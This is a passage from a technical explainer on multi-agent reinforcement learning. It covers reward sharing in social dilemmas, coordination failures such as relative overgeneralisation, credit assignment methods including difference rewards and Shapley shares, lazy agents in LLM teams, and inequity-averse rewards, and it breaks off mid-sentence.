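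Babes and colleagues took the shaping potentials from win-stay, lose-shift, which they call Pavlov. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no exploration, two Pavlov players each expect a return of 30 after matching actions, because both then cooperate, and 28 after a mismatch, because both defect once before cooperating. If a shaped agent's estimates start at these values and its partner is cooperating, another round of cooperation is worth $3 + 0.9 \times 30 = 30$, which matches its estimate. Defecting is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 28 = 29.2$, so the agent lowers its estimate for defection.

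In 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds, Babes and colleagues paired each kind of agent with an ordinary Q-learner and averaged its payoff over the last 5,000 rounds:

| Agent | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary Q-learner | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Shaping improved the worse runs but left the median almost unchanged. Babes and colleagues describe the shaped agent's payoff as around 3 at every percentile, which overstates a payoff of 2.25. Tit-for-tat did better against this partner, but it earned 3 against a partner that always cooperates, because it cooperated too. The shaped agent learned to exploit that partner and earned 3.97.

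The method depends on the two agents' learning rates. If the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts first and the advantage disappears. The shaped agent then does what is best for itself, because its bonuses never made it worthwhile to cooperate with an unresponsive partner. An agent with a permanent prosocial reward can keep cooperating with such a partner at its own expense.

### When the agent pays for its partner's gain

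Being prosocial in a Stag Hunt can raise an agent's own payoff, but only if its partner responds. Suppose the partner hunts half the time and never learns, again with $g = -2$. The fully prosocial agent hunts, because one half is above its threshold of 0.375. Its own average payoff is then 0, compared with 1 if it foraged. The partner's average rises from −0.5 to 1.5, and the total rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Whenever an unresponsive partner's probability of hunting is between 0.375 and 0.75, the agent's training reward favours hunting even though foraging would give it a higher payoff of its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer accordingly advise selfish play against partners that do not adapt enough.

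In a social dilemma, prosociality can benefit agents if both are prosocial, but an adaptive partner makes a lone prosocial agent worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fully prosocial agent's training reward against a cooperator is 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. Against a defector, it is 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The agent therefore always cooperates, and a selfish partner learns to defect. Compared with mutual defection, their total payoff rises from 2 to 5, but the prosocial agent's own payoff falls from 1 to 0. If both agents are fully prosocial, they both cooperate and earn 3 each.

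*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* considers rewarding one language-model agent with the sum of both payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but finds that at equilibrium that agent cooperates while its partner defects. The paper instead raises the agent's reward only for mutual cooperation and trains it to take account of how its partner learns. In all five runs, both agents learned to cooperate, and the selfish partner earned 2.86 per round, compared with 1 when both agents were selfish.

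An agent can also protect itself by making its cooperation conditional. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that never sees its partner's payoffs. It predicts how the partner will respond to each of its actions, then estimates the partner's value by applying its own value estimates with the roles swapped. Adding the partner's estimated value to its own works much like a prosocial reward, but an ordinary learner can easily exploit an agent that does only this. The agent therefore also learns a second policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value, and it switches between the two policies according to how the partner behaves. In the paper's experiments, one such agent led ordinary learners to cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. The method covers only two players, who must have the same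 actions and the same ranking of outcomes.

Sharing also makes rewards noisier relative to the effect of an agent's own actions. If those actions barely affect its partner, the partner's payoff adds random variation to the training reward but little information about the agent's choices. Suppose the two payoffs vary independently and by the same amount. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the training reward has half the variance of the agent's own payoff, but the agent's action also has half the effect on it. The number of samples needed to tell a good action from a bad one is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect, so the agent needs about twice as many.

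An agent with a weight above one half may also lower the total payoff, because it will accept a loss larger than its partner's gain. An agent with $\alpha \le 0.5$ gives up some of its own payoff only if its partner gains at least as much, but at $\alpha = 0.9$ it will give up almost 9 points to give its partner 1. In the example Stag Hunt, a selfless agent hunts even if its partner hunts only 1 per cent of the time. The agent then loses 2.96 per round on average, and its partner gains 0.04. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer used no weight above 0.5 in their experiments.

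Weighting both agents' payoffs equally can still produce strange behaviour if the game counts a transfer between them as a net gain. In one version of Agar.io, Tang and colleagues rewarded an agent for any mass it ate but did not penalise the agent that lost it. With a fully shared reward, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner until the larger one came to eat it.

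## Why can agents with one common reward still fail to coordinate?

Designers often give a team one reward because scoring the team's result is easier than scoring each member's contribution, as Huh and Mohapatra (2023) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. A common reward removes conflicts of interest, since no agent can gain at another's expense. A central controller that chose every agent's action would face an ordinary Markov decision process, with each joint action treated as a single action. It could try the joint actions, compare their rewards and choose the best.

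Separate learners each choose only one part of the joint action. Garrido-Merchán explains that when agents share a reward, any change that raises one agent's reward raises everyone's, so agents that make only such changes, one at a time, can never return to an earlier joint action. They must stop at an equilibrium, but it may be Pareto-inferior, meaning that all of them would get a higher reward at a different equilibrium.

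### The climb game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, gave the standard example, the climb game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. Early in training, however, each agent's partner acts almost at random, so an agent's estimate for an action is close to the average of that action's row or column:

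| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent's average | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Column agent's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

Both agents abandon A because it can earn them −30, and they settle on C, where they earn 5. This is not an equilibrium, because the row agent finds that it can earn 6 by switching to B while the column agent keeps choosing C. Once the row agent has switched, the column agent finds that B would earn 7 and switches too. Now neither can improve alone, since a switch to A would earn −30. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed this path and stayed at the equilibrium worth 7.

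Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average across the partner's possible actions. In the climb game, if the column agent splits its other choices evenly between B and C, A is the row agent's best choice only when the column agent chooses A more than 61 per cent of the time.

Two fully prosocial agents in the two-action Stag Hunt also have a common reward, yet they learn to hunt if both start by hunting half the time. They can do so because each has only two actions, and relative overgeneralisation needs at least three per agent, as Wei and Luke (2016) note in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*. Suppose each agent has two actions, the better equilibrium pays $a$, the worse pays $d$, and the two mismatches pay $b$ and $c$. If its partner acts at random, the row agent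 prefers the worse equilibrium's action only if $c + d > a + b$, and the column agent only if $b + d > a + c$. Both conditions can't hold, because adding them gives $d > a$, and $a$ is the larger payoff. In a game with many states, each agent has many possible policies, so the problem can return, as it probably did for the agents that Tang and colleagues trained on a shared reward in Monster-Hunt.

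Observing the partner's actions does not help much by itself. Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that observed both actions and learned a value for each of the nine joint actions. Such an agent can learn that the reward is 11 when both agents choose A, but it still weights that reward by how often its partner has chosen A.

### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient updates

Most remedies make an agent give less weight to bad results, on the grounds that its partner may have caused them. In a game with one state, an ordinary Q-learner that takes action $a$ and receives reward $r$ updates its estimate by

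$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. If its partner acts at random, the estimate tends towards the average reward.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, is fully optimistic. It raises an action's estimate $Q(a)$ to the reward $r$ if $r$ is higher and otherwise leaves the estimate unchanged. In the climb game, the row agent's estimates become 11, 7 and 5 and the column agent's become 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A. The algorithm also keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate, so that two copies settle on the same one of several equally good equilibria. That rule relies on both agents using it, and a person may not.

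Hysteretic Q-learning, from Matignon and colleagues in 2007, discounts bad results without ignoring them. It uses the learning rate $\alpha$ when $r$ is above the estimate and a smaller rate $\beta$ when $r$ is below it. Setting $\beta = \alpha$ gives ordinary Q-learning, and $\beta = 0$ gives an agent that never lowers an estimate. (Wei and Luke write that $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary Q-learning, which is a slip.) Suppose the partner chooses at random and both rates are small. An estimate stops moving when its upward and downward steps balance. For the row agent's action A, if $\beta = \alpha/10$, this happens where

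$$11 - Q = \tfrac{1}{10}\,\big[(Q - 0) + (Q + 30)\big],$$

which gives $Q = 6.7$. The same calculation gives 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, so A now ranks first. Both agents rank A first whenever $\beta$ is less than a seventh of $\alpha$.

Optimism misleads agents when rewards are random, because a high reward may be luck. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) describes a version of the climb game in which two agents that both choose B receive either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but a fully optimistic agent values B at 14 and prefers it to A. A hysteretic agent with $\beta = \alpha/10$ does little better. If its partner always chooses B, its estimate for B settles at 12.7. To bring that estimate below 11, the reward when both choose A, $\beta$ would have to exceed 27 per cent of $\alpha$, which is too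 high to overcome relative overgeneralisation.

Lenient learning changes the treatment of bad results over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, describe agents that ignore many low rewards early in training, while their teammates are still exploring, and fewer later on. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature $T$ that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its estimate. It learns from a lower one with probability

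$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)},$$

where $\theta$ sets how long the leniency lasts. With $\theta = 1$, this probability is 2 per cent at the start and 63 per cent after about 780 uses of the action. The agent therefore begins as an optimist and ends as an ordinary Q-learner, which can correct estimates inflated by luck.

Wei and Luke tested these algorithms on three versions of the climb game with the same average rewards. They tuned each algorithm separately for each version and ran it 10,000 times. The table shows how often both agents learned to choose A:

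| Algorithm | Fixed rewards | Some random rewards | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed (optimistic) | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Leniency was the only one of these methods that handled both difficulties well, but it needed a different value of $\theta$ depending on how random the rewards were. The tuned value was ten million when all rewards were fixed, a thousand when some were random and ten when all were random. A designer who doesn't know how random the rewards are would have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

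These learners had much less trouble settling on the same convention. In a game with two equally good equilibria and a penalty when the agents chose different ones, every algorithm, including ordinary Q-learning, succeeded in more than 99 per cent of runs. Once one agent happens to favour one equilibrium, its partner soon earns more by matching it.

### Deep versions

Neural Q-learners face a further difficulty because they train on stored experience, much of it from a time when the partner behaved differently. A hysteretic network makes smaller changes when an experience would lower an estimate. A lenient network stores with each experience a leniency value that determines whether that experience may lower an estimate. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that lenient networks were more likely than hysteretic ones to reach the best policy in tasks where two agents carried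 an object together.

Palmer and colleagues then tested both methods on a harder task, in which two firefighters on a grid each pick up an explosive, an extinguisher or a fire blanket, and then put out a fire together. The rewards follow the pattern of the climb game, with the explosive as action A. The agents could see each other choose in one layout, but in the other they chose out of sight and could not change their choices afterwards.

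Both methods did well in most cases when the choices were visible, because an agent that sees its partner take the explosive no longer has to average over what the partner might do. When the choices were hidden, the agents often ended up with worse equipment, especially if rewards were random. The game had an estimated 16 million combinations of state and action, so agents with lenient networks took a long time to become less lenient. Shortening this period made them vulnerable to spells of poor coordination.

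Palmer and colleagues' method learns a normal range of total reward for each piece of equipment and discards whole episodes whose total falls below that range. With this method, the agents mostly learned to take the explosive in both layouts, even with random rewards. But the method requires information about which choice each episode represents, and the experimenters supplied it by hand.

Relative overgeneralisation can persist even when agents are trained together. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, describe it in MADDPG, a neural method in which each agent's value estimates use everyone's actions during training. Each agent still judges its own actions against its teammates' past behaviour, including their random exploration. Sheng and colleagues prove that agents can avoid the problem if, during training, each one expects the others to follow the best joint policy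 and, after training, its expectations match their actual behaviour. Their agents form these expectations through repeated negotiation. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats relative overgeneralisation as an open difficulty, and connects optimistic updates to the risk-seeking preferences that make agents more willing to hunt in a Stag Hunt.

### Whose work earned the reward?

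Even if a team has only one equilibrium, its members may struggle to learn it, because a common reward carries little information about what each of them contributed. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the team grows. Two agents that share their payoffs equally each need about twice as many samples to tell a good action from a bad one as they would if each saw only its own payoff. More generally, if the team's reward is the sum of $n$ independent contributions with equal variance, each agent needs $n$ times as many samples.

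Exploration makes the shared reward noisier. If each of $n$ agents explores independently with probability $\varepsilon$ on each step, the probability that at least one explores is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ten agents that each explore 5 per cent of the time, at least one explores on about 40 per cent of steps. An agent that made the right choice may often get a low reward because another agent was exploring.

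Some agents that share a common reward stop contributing, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. Suppose one robot has learned to shift 10 pallets an hour. A skilled second robot would raise the total to 15, but one that is still learning gets in the way and lowers it to 8. Since each robot's reward is the team's total, the second robot receives 10 for standing still and 8 for trying, so it learns to stand still before it is good enough to help. Authors often call this free-riding, but unlike a free-rider in a social dilemma, the idle robot would itself earn more if it became a competent helper.

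Designers can respond by giving each agent a mixture of the common reward and an individual reward, or by keeping the common goal and calculating each agent's contribution to it.

### Difference rewards and Shapley shares

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result without the agent. More generally, the designer compares the agent's action with a default action $c_i$, such as doing nothing:

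$$D_i(a) = u(a) - u(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $u$ is the common reward and $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. If the contributions simply add up, and the comparison holds the others' luck fixed, everyone else's contribution cancels. The noise then no longer grows with the team.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents that clear pallets from a warehouse. Agents 1 and 2 can each shift 10 pallets alone, and agent 3 can shift 4. Agents 1 and 2 together shift 26, either of them paired with agent 3 shifts 16, and all three shift 36. Agent 3's difference reward is $36 - 26 = 10$, and the other two get $36 - 16 = 20$ each. These rewards add up to 50, although the team shifted only 36 pallets. The sum is larger because the agents work better together than apart, and each difference reward counts all of the benefit that would disappear if that agent left.

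The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each agent adds to the team over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Agent 3 adds 4 pallets if it joins first, 6 if it joins second and 10 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so its share is $(4 + 6 + 10)/3 = 6.67$ pallets.

| | Common reward | Difference reward | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
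| Agent 1 | 36 | 20 | 14.67 |
| Agent 2 | 36 | 20 | 14.67 |
| Agent 3 | 36 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Sum | | 50 | 36 |

Shapley shares take a lot of computation. A difference reward needs one comparison per agent, while an exact Shapley share needs $2^{n-1}$ in a team of $n$ agents, or 4 for a team of three and 524,288 for a team of twenty. Practical methods therefore sample some of the possible orders in which agents could join the team.

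The larger sum of the difference rewards does no harm if each agent chooses its actions using only its own reward. The term that $D_i$ subtracts depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent $i$'s, so agent $i$'s actions keep the same ranking. Garrido-Merchán proves that the game also keeps the same pure equilibria. For the same reason, a difference reward cannot prevent relative overgeneralisation. With C as the default action in the climb game, the row agent's averages against a random partner become −8, −7.3 and 0. All three fall by the same amount, so C still ranks first.

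Training agents directly on their Shapley shares can change the equilibria, so a fair division of the team's result is not always a good training signal. If C is again the default and both agents choose B, the team earns 7, which is 2 more than the default outcome. The row agent's share of this gain is 4 and the column agent's is −2. The column agent would get 0 by returning to C, so it has a reason to switch, even though the team's reward would fall from 7 to 6.

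Another approach, value decomposition, trains a network to express the team's value in terms of a separate value for each agent. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest value. The simplest version adds the separate values. The more flexible QMIX requires only that the team's value never falls when an agent's value rises. Neither can represent the climb game, where A is the column agent's best action if the row agent chooses A and one of its worst if the row agent chooses B. If the additive version trains on random play, its best fit ranks each agent's actions by their average rewards, and both agents choose C.

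### Teams of language models

In recent systems, the agents are often large language models that take turns working on a problem and receive one reward for the final answer. Each can read what the earlier ones wrote, so relative overgeneralisation is probably a smaller problem for them than for agents that must choose at the same time. Credit assignment is still a central difficulty.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a two-agent system called ReMA. One agent plans and monitors the work while the other does the reasoning, and training gives every turn the same credit. To measure a message's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the predicted next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence on the conversation before training, but afterwards the reasoning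 agent had much less and often returned blanks, summaries or copies of the planner's text.

Training brought no visible benefit on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The score was 75.0 per cent before training and 74.4 per cent afterwards, a difference of three problems. Instructions to avoid trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 per cent but only partly restored the reasoning agent's influence.

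Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both succeed, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. The agents therefore learn to finish in fewer turns, and lazy conversations tend to be short. They also say the formula penalises short conversations less when both fail, but a larger weight implies a larger penalty, so the bias they describe should come from successes. Removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it. Their full method, which also rewards messages that influence the next step and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, raised the score to 78.4 per cent.

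Text-based teams have one advantage over robots because a computer can return to an earlier point in a conversation. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message with an alternative, let the team continue to the end, and compare the final rewards. This resembles a difference reward, but it compares the message with others that the same agent might have written. Deleting the message would give later agents an input they would not normally see, and would distort comparisons between agents in a way that averaging more runs would not fix.

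For a two-agent team, ranking the alternative messages by four continuations each gave a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from a separate set of sixteen. A neural network trained to predict the messages' value from the same runs reached a correlation of only 0.29. A team trained with Chen and colleagues' method scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 than a team trained with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score.

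The benefit of estimating each agent's credit separately depends on the task. In *COSAC* (2026), teams of four small language models answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, teams with separate credit estimates reached a final reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a method without them. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the method without them had the higher average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

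The computation required limits all these methods in larger teams. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says that straightforward comparisons take too much computation for long texts and proposes approximations that need less. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Shapley sampling impractical for teams of the size that companies use. Chen and colleagues' method needs at least two alternatives for every message it evaluates, so eight runs per problem are too few for a conversation of five messages. It also requires a record of everything that affects later messages. If an agent changes something outside the conversation that the computer cannot restore, the comparison is no longer exact.

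## How much reward should agents share, and in what form?

Because a common reward makes credit assignment hard, designers have tried sharing only part of the reward, and some have rewarded agents for an equal division as well as a high total. They have mostly tested these designs in two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow faster if more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. (Peysakhovich and Lerer's game of young and mature plants has the same name but different rules.) In most versions, agents can also fine each other. Maps and group sizes vary, so total rewards from different studies are not comparable.

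### The least sharing that removes a dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, treat sharing as a contract that the players sign before the game. Each of $n$ players keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

With two players, this is the $\alpha$-weighted reward with $\alpha = 1 - s$, except that the players actually transfer payoffs to each other. When $s = 1/n$, all players receive the same reward.

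Willis and colleagues look for the largest $s$ at which cooperating is every player's best choice whatever the others do. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, before sharing. The defector keeps $s$ of its gain and bears $1-s$ of the other player's loss. These amounts are equal when $s = 3(1-s)$, which gives $s = 3/4$, so the players need to hand over only a quarter of their rewards. In a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is $2/3$, which agrees with the formula for $\alpha^*$ given earlier.

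Such a contract exists in every game that Willis and colleagues count as a social dilemma, because their definition requires each switch to cooperation to raise the total payoff. The Stag Hunt with $g = -2$ does not meet this requirement. If both agents are foraging and one switches to hunting, the total payoff falls, so mutual foraging remains an equilibrium even under a common reward.

Players who share equally with everyone else must give away a larger fraction of their rewards as the group grows. Suppose each player's cooperation gives 3 to one neighbour in a ring. Players can then keep at most $3/(n+2)$ of their rewards in a group of $n$, which is 60 per cent in a group of three but only 25 per cent in a group of ten. Most of what each player gives away goes to players whose choices do not affect that player. If players share only with the neighbour who can help them, they can keep 75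 per cent in a group of any size. Willis and colleagues find the best contract with a linear program, but it needs one condition for each player and each combination of the others' actions, or about 10 million for 20 players.

Equal sharing also fails if the best outcome requires players to take different roles. In one three-player game, total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. A symmetric contract leaves the players in identical positions, so it cannot determine which one should defect. They need either a shared signal or an unequal contract that assigns the roles in advance.

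A player can gain by giving away some of its reward even if the other player gives nothing back. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that only player 1 commits to give slightly more than a third of its reward to the other player. Player 2 then does best by cooperating, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 defects, earns 4 and keeps about 2.67, while player 2 receives about 1.33. Both get more than the 1 they would earn from mutual defection, though their total is 4 rather than the 6 from mutual cooperation. A lone prosocial agent that gave away none of its reward would earn 0 in this game.

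These contracts need a currency that all players value equally and some means of enforcement. They may also be hard to agree on. In Chicken, where defecting is better than cooperating only if the other player cooperates, a player who expects the other to cooperate can earn 4 by defecting. Signing the contract would reduce that to 3.

Gifting is a looser kind of transfer, in which agents can give away reward as an action during the game. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues tried it in the Stag Hunt. A gift that the recipient gets regardless of what it does cannot change which action is best for it, so the giver has to learn when to give. Willis and colleagues prefer a single advance commitment because a gifting policy must cover every state and joint action. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) note in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* that some versions of gifting create the extra reward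 instead of taking it from the giver.

### How much sharing learning agents need

In a game with many states, nobody can work out the limit on $s$ by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training seven agents. The researchers began with selfish agents and added more one at a time. In Harvest, groups of up to four preserved the apples, but groups of five or more stripped the patches because each agent bore a smaller part of the future loss. The researchers then lowered $s$ in steps and kept training. Full sharing among seven agents corresponds to $s = 0.14$.

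| Share kept, $s$ | Total reward in Harvest | Total reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Harvest, the total nearly doubled as $s$ fell from 0.33 to 0.29, and further sharing brought no improvement. At 0.29, an agent's own apple counts two and a half times as much as an apple that any one other agent picks. Willis and colleagues put the limit in Cleanup at 0.25, but that figure depends on their 10 per cent significance level. At the more usual 5 per cent, 0.29 would also pass. They did only five runs at each value, and the lower values of $s$ came later in training, so those agents had also trained for longer.

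In a second experiment, which avoids the problem of unequal practice, Willis and colleagues started again from agents that had learned the game alone and trained separate groups with different values of $s$. In both games, the groups at the estimated limit did better than those with full sharing. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can tell more easily what its actions achieve. From this starting point, agents that kept slightly more than the limit also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. Agents therefore need to share more to escape an established selfish equilibrium than to avoid one.

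The estimated limit is the least sharing at which agents do as well as they would with a common reward, but that can be a low standard. In Harvest, seven cooperating agents collected less in total than one agent alone on the map.

Sharing reward did not help in a third game, where agents eat mushrooms of several colours. Total reward fell slightly as $s$ fell. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does best by eating the kind that benefits everyone. Agents that ate the other kind had failed to learn about this delayed benefit, and changing their incentives could not correct that.

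### Sharing within teams

Another way to limit sharing is to divide the agents into teams. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), Radke, Larson and Brecht gave each agent only the average reward of its own team. They trained six agents in Cleanup, with eight runs for each arrangement. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six, and six selfish agents earned least.

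Radke and colleagues attribute this to a better division of labour. With one team of six, usually four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples. With smaller teams, usually two cleaned and four picked, which still kept the river clean enough. But with three teams of two, one team did no cleaning and relied on the other two teams to do it. Total reward was high but less equally distributed than with two teams of three.

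In their credo paper, Radke and colleagues let agents mix three rewards:

$$R_i^{\text{credo}} = \psi R_i + \phi\,\bar R_{\text{team}} + \omega\,\bar R_{\text{all}}, \qquad \psi + \phi + \omega = 1.$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{team}}$ is the average reward in the agent's team and $\bar R_{\text{all}}$ is the average across all agents. An agent must therefore know its teammates' rewards and, if $\omega$ is above zero, the average for the whole group. Radke and colleagues tested these mixtures in the prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup. They report that a population can earn over 30 per cent more when its agents partly pursue personal or team rewards than when all of them pursue the group's reward. Two such mixtures also divided the rewards roughly equally.

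The gain probably comes from easier learning, since full sharing already gives agents a full incentive to raise the total reward. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. It found that some team structures help agents specialise, while large teams do worse because credit assignment is harder.

Teams can also cooperate with outsiders. In Radke and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, 30 agents met in random pairs, and each could see which team its partner belonged to. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 1 and gave its partner a benefit. In a single round, cooperating with an outsider only lowers the team's reward. With five teams of six and a benefit of 2, agents cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. With a benefit of 5, they learned to cooperate with both.

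### Penalties for inequality

Agents can also learn from differences between rewards. In a model of human preferences by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted this model to stochastic games. Agents seldom earn rewards at the same moment, so the comparison uses a running total for each player that fades with time, $e_j^t = \gamma\lambda e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$. The agent's training reward is

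$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\kappa}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\, 0).$$

The weight $\kappa$ penalises an agent for having less reward than others, and $\beta$ penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues liken the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. Both penalties require each agent to see every other agent's running total of reward.

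Envy and guilt have opposite effects in the Stag Hunt with $g = -2$. A lone hunter is 3 behind its partner, and a lone forager is 3 ahead. The probability of the partner hunting at which hunting becomes worthwhile is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{3 + 3\kappa}{4 + 3\kappa + 3\beta}.$$

Guilt with a weight of 1 lowers this threshold from 0.75 to 0.43, while envy with the same weight raises it to 0.86. The threshold never reaches zero, however large the guilt, because two foragers earn the same reward and so incur neither penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, guilt with a weight of 0.4 or more makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too.

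Hughes and colleagues trained agents in groups of five. In Cleanup, guilt worked well because an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In groups of guilty agents, two members regularly cleaned a lot. Envy brought no improvement in Cleanup.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples. It fined agents that overharvested, which narrowed the gap in rewards and taught them to take less. The group lost much of its reward to these fines. In both games, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy penalty, which suggests that the penalty mainly gives agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

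Hughes and colleagues found that guilt produces cooperation only when most agents in the group have it. They infer that guilty agents are "quite exploitable", but this finding does not by itself show that selfish agents profit from the guilty ones.

### Target angles and mixed populations

Social value orientation is a measure from social psychology of how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target for dividing rewards. If an agent earns $r_i$ and the others earn $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the division corresponds to an angle, and the agent loses reward as that angle moves away from its target $\theta_i^*$:

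$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^* - \theta_i\big|.$$

A target of 0° favours divisions in which the agent earns everything, 45° favours equality and 90° favours divisions in which the others earn everything. The agent must see everyone's rewards, smoothed over time. Unlike a fully prosocial reward, a target of 45° is met whenever rewards are equal, whether high or low.

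McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, from which they drew groups of five to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In uniform populations all agents had the same target. In mixed populations the targets varied around an average. The table gives the total reward at the end of training for some of them:

| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 1 |
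| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Equality alone achieved little in the uniform populations with a target of 45°. Uniform populations with a target of 90° earned much more, but a few agents received most of the reward. Some agents had to pick the apples even though every agent preferred the others to earn, so a few specialised in collecting while most came to serve the others. They kept these roles whichever five agents were playing.

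Agents in mixed populations were more versatile. Their partners' targets varied from one group to the next, and the agents did not all have the same reason to leave the apples to someone else. McKee and colleagues estimated how general the learned policies were from the median agent's return, which a few high-scoring specialists cannot raise much. In Harvest, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. In one mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets did more to preserve the shared resource. In Harvest, they left the last apples in a patch and kept their distance from other harvesters. In Cleanup, they went to clean the river while there were still apples to pick.

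However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the best mixed populations had an average target of 75° and McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at that angle. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the totals were close. Among mixed populations with high averages, a wider spread of targets raised the median return slightly in Harvest but had no significant effect in Cleanup. The researchers also did not test the agents with partners from outside their own population, which would measure generality more directly.

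### Altruism and fairness together

A reward can favour both high totals and equal division. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a formula that economists apply to goods that partly substitute for each other. With $\alpha$ again as the partner's weight, it reads

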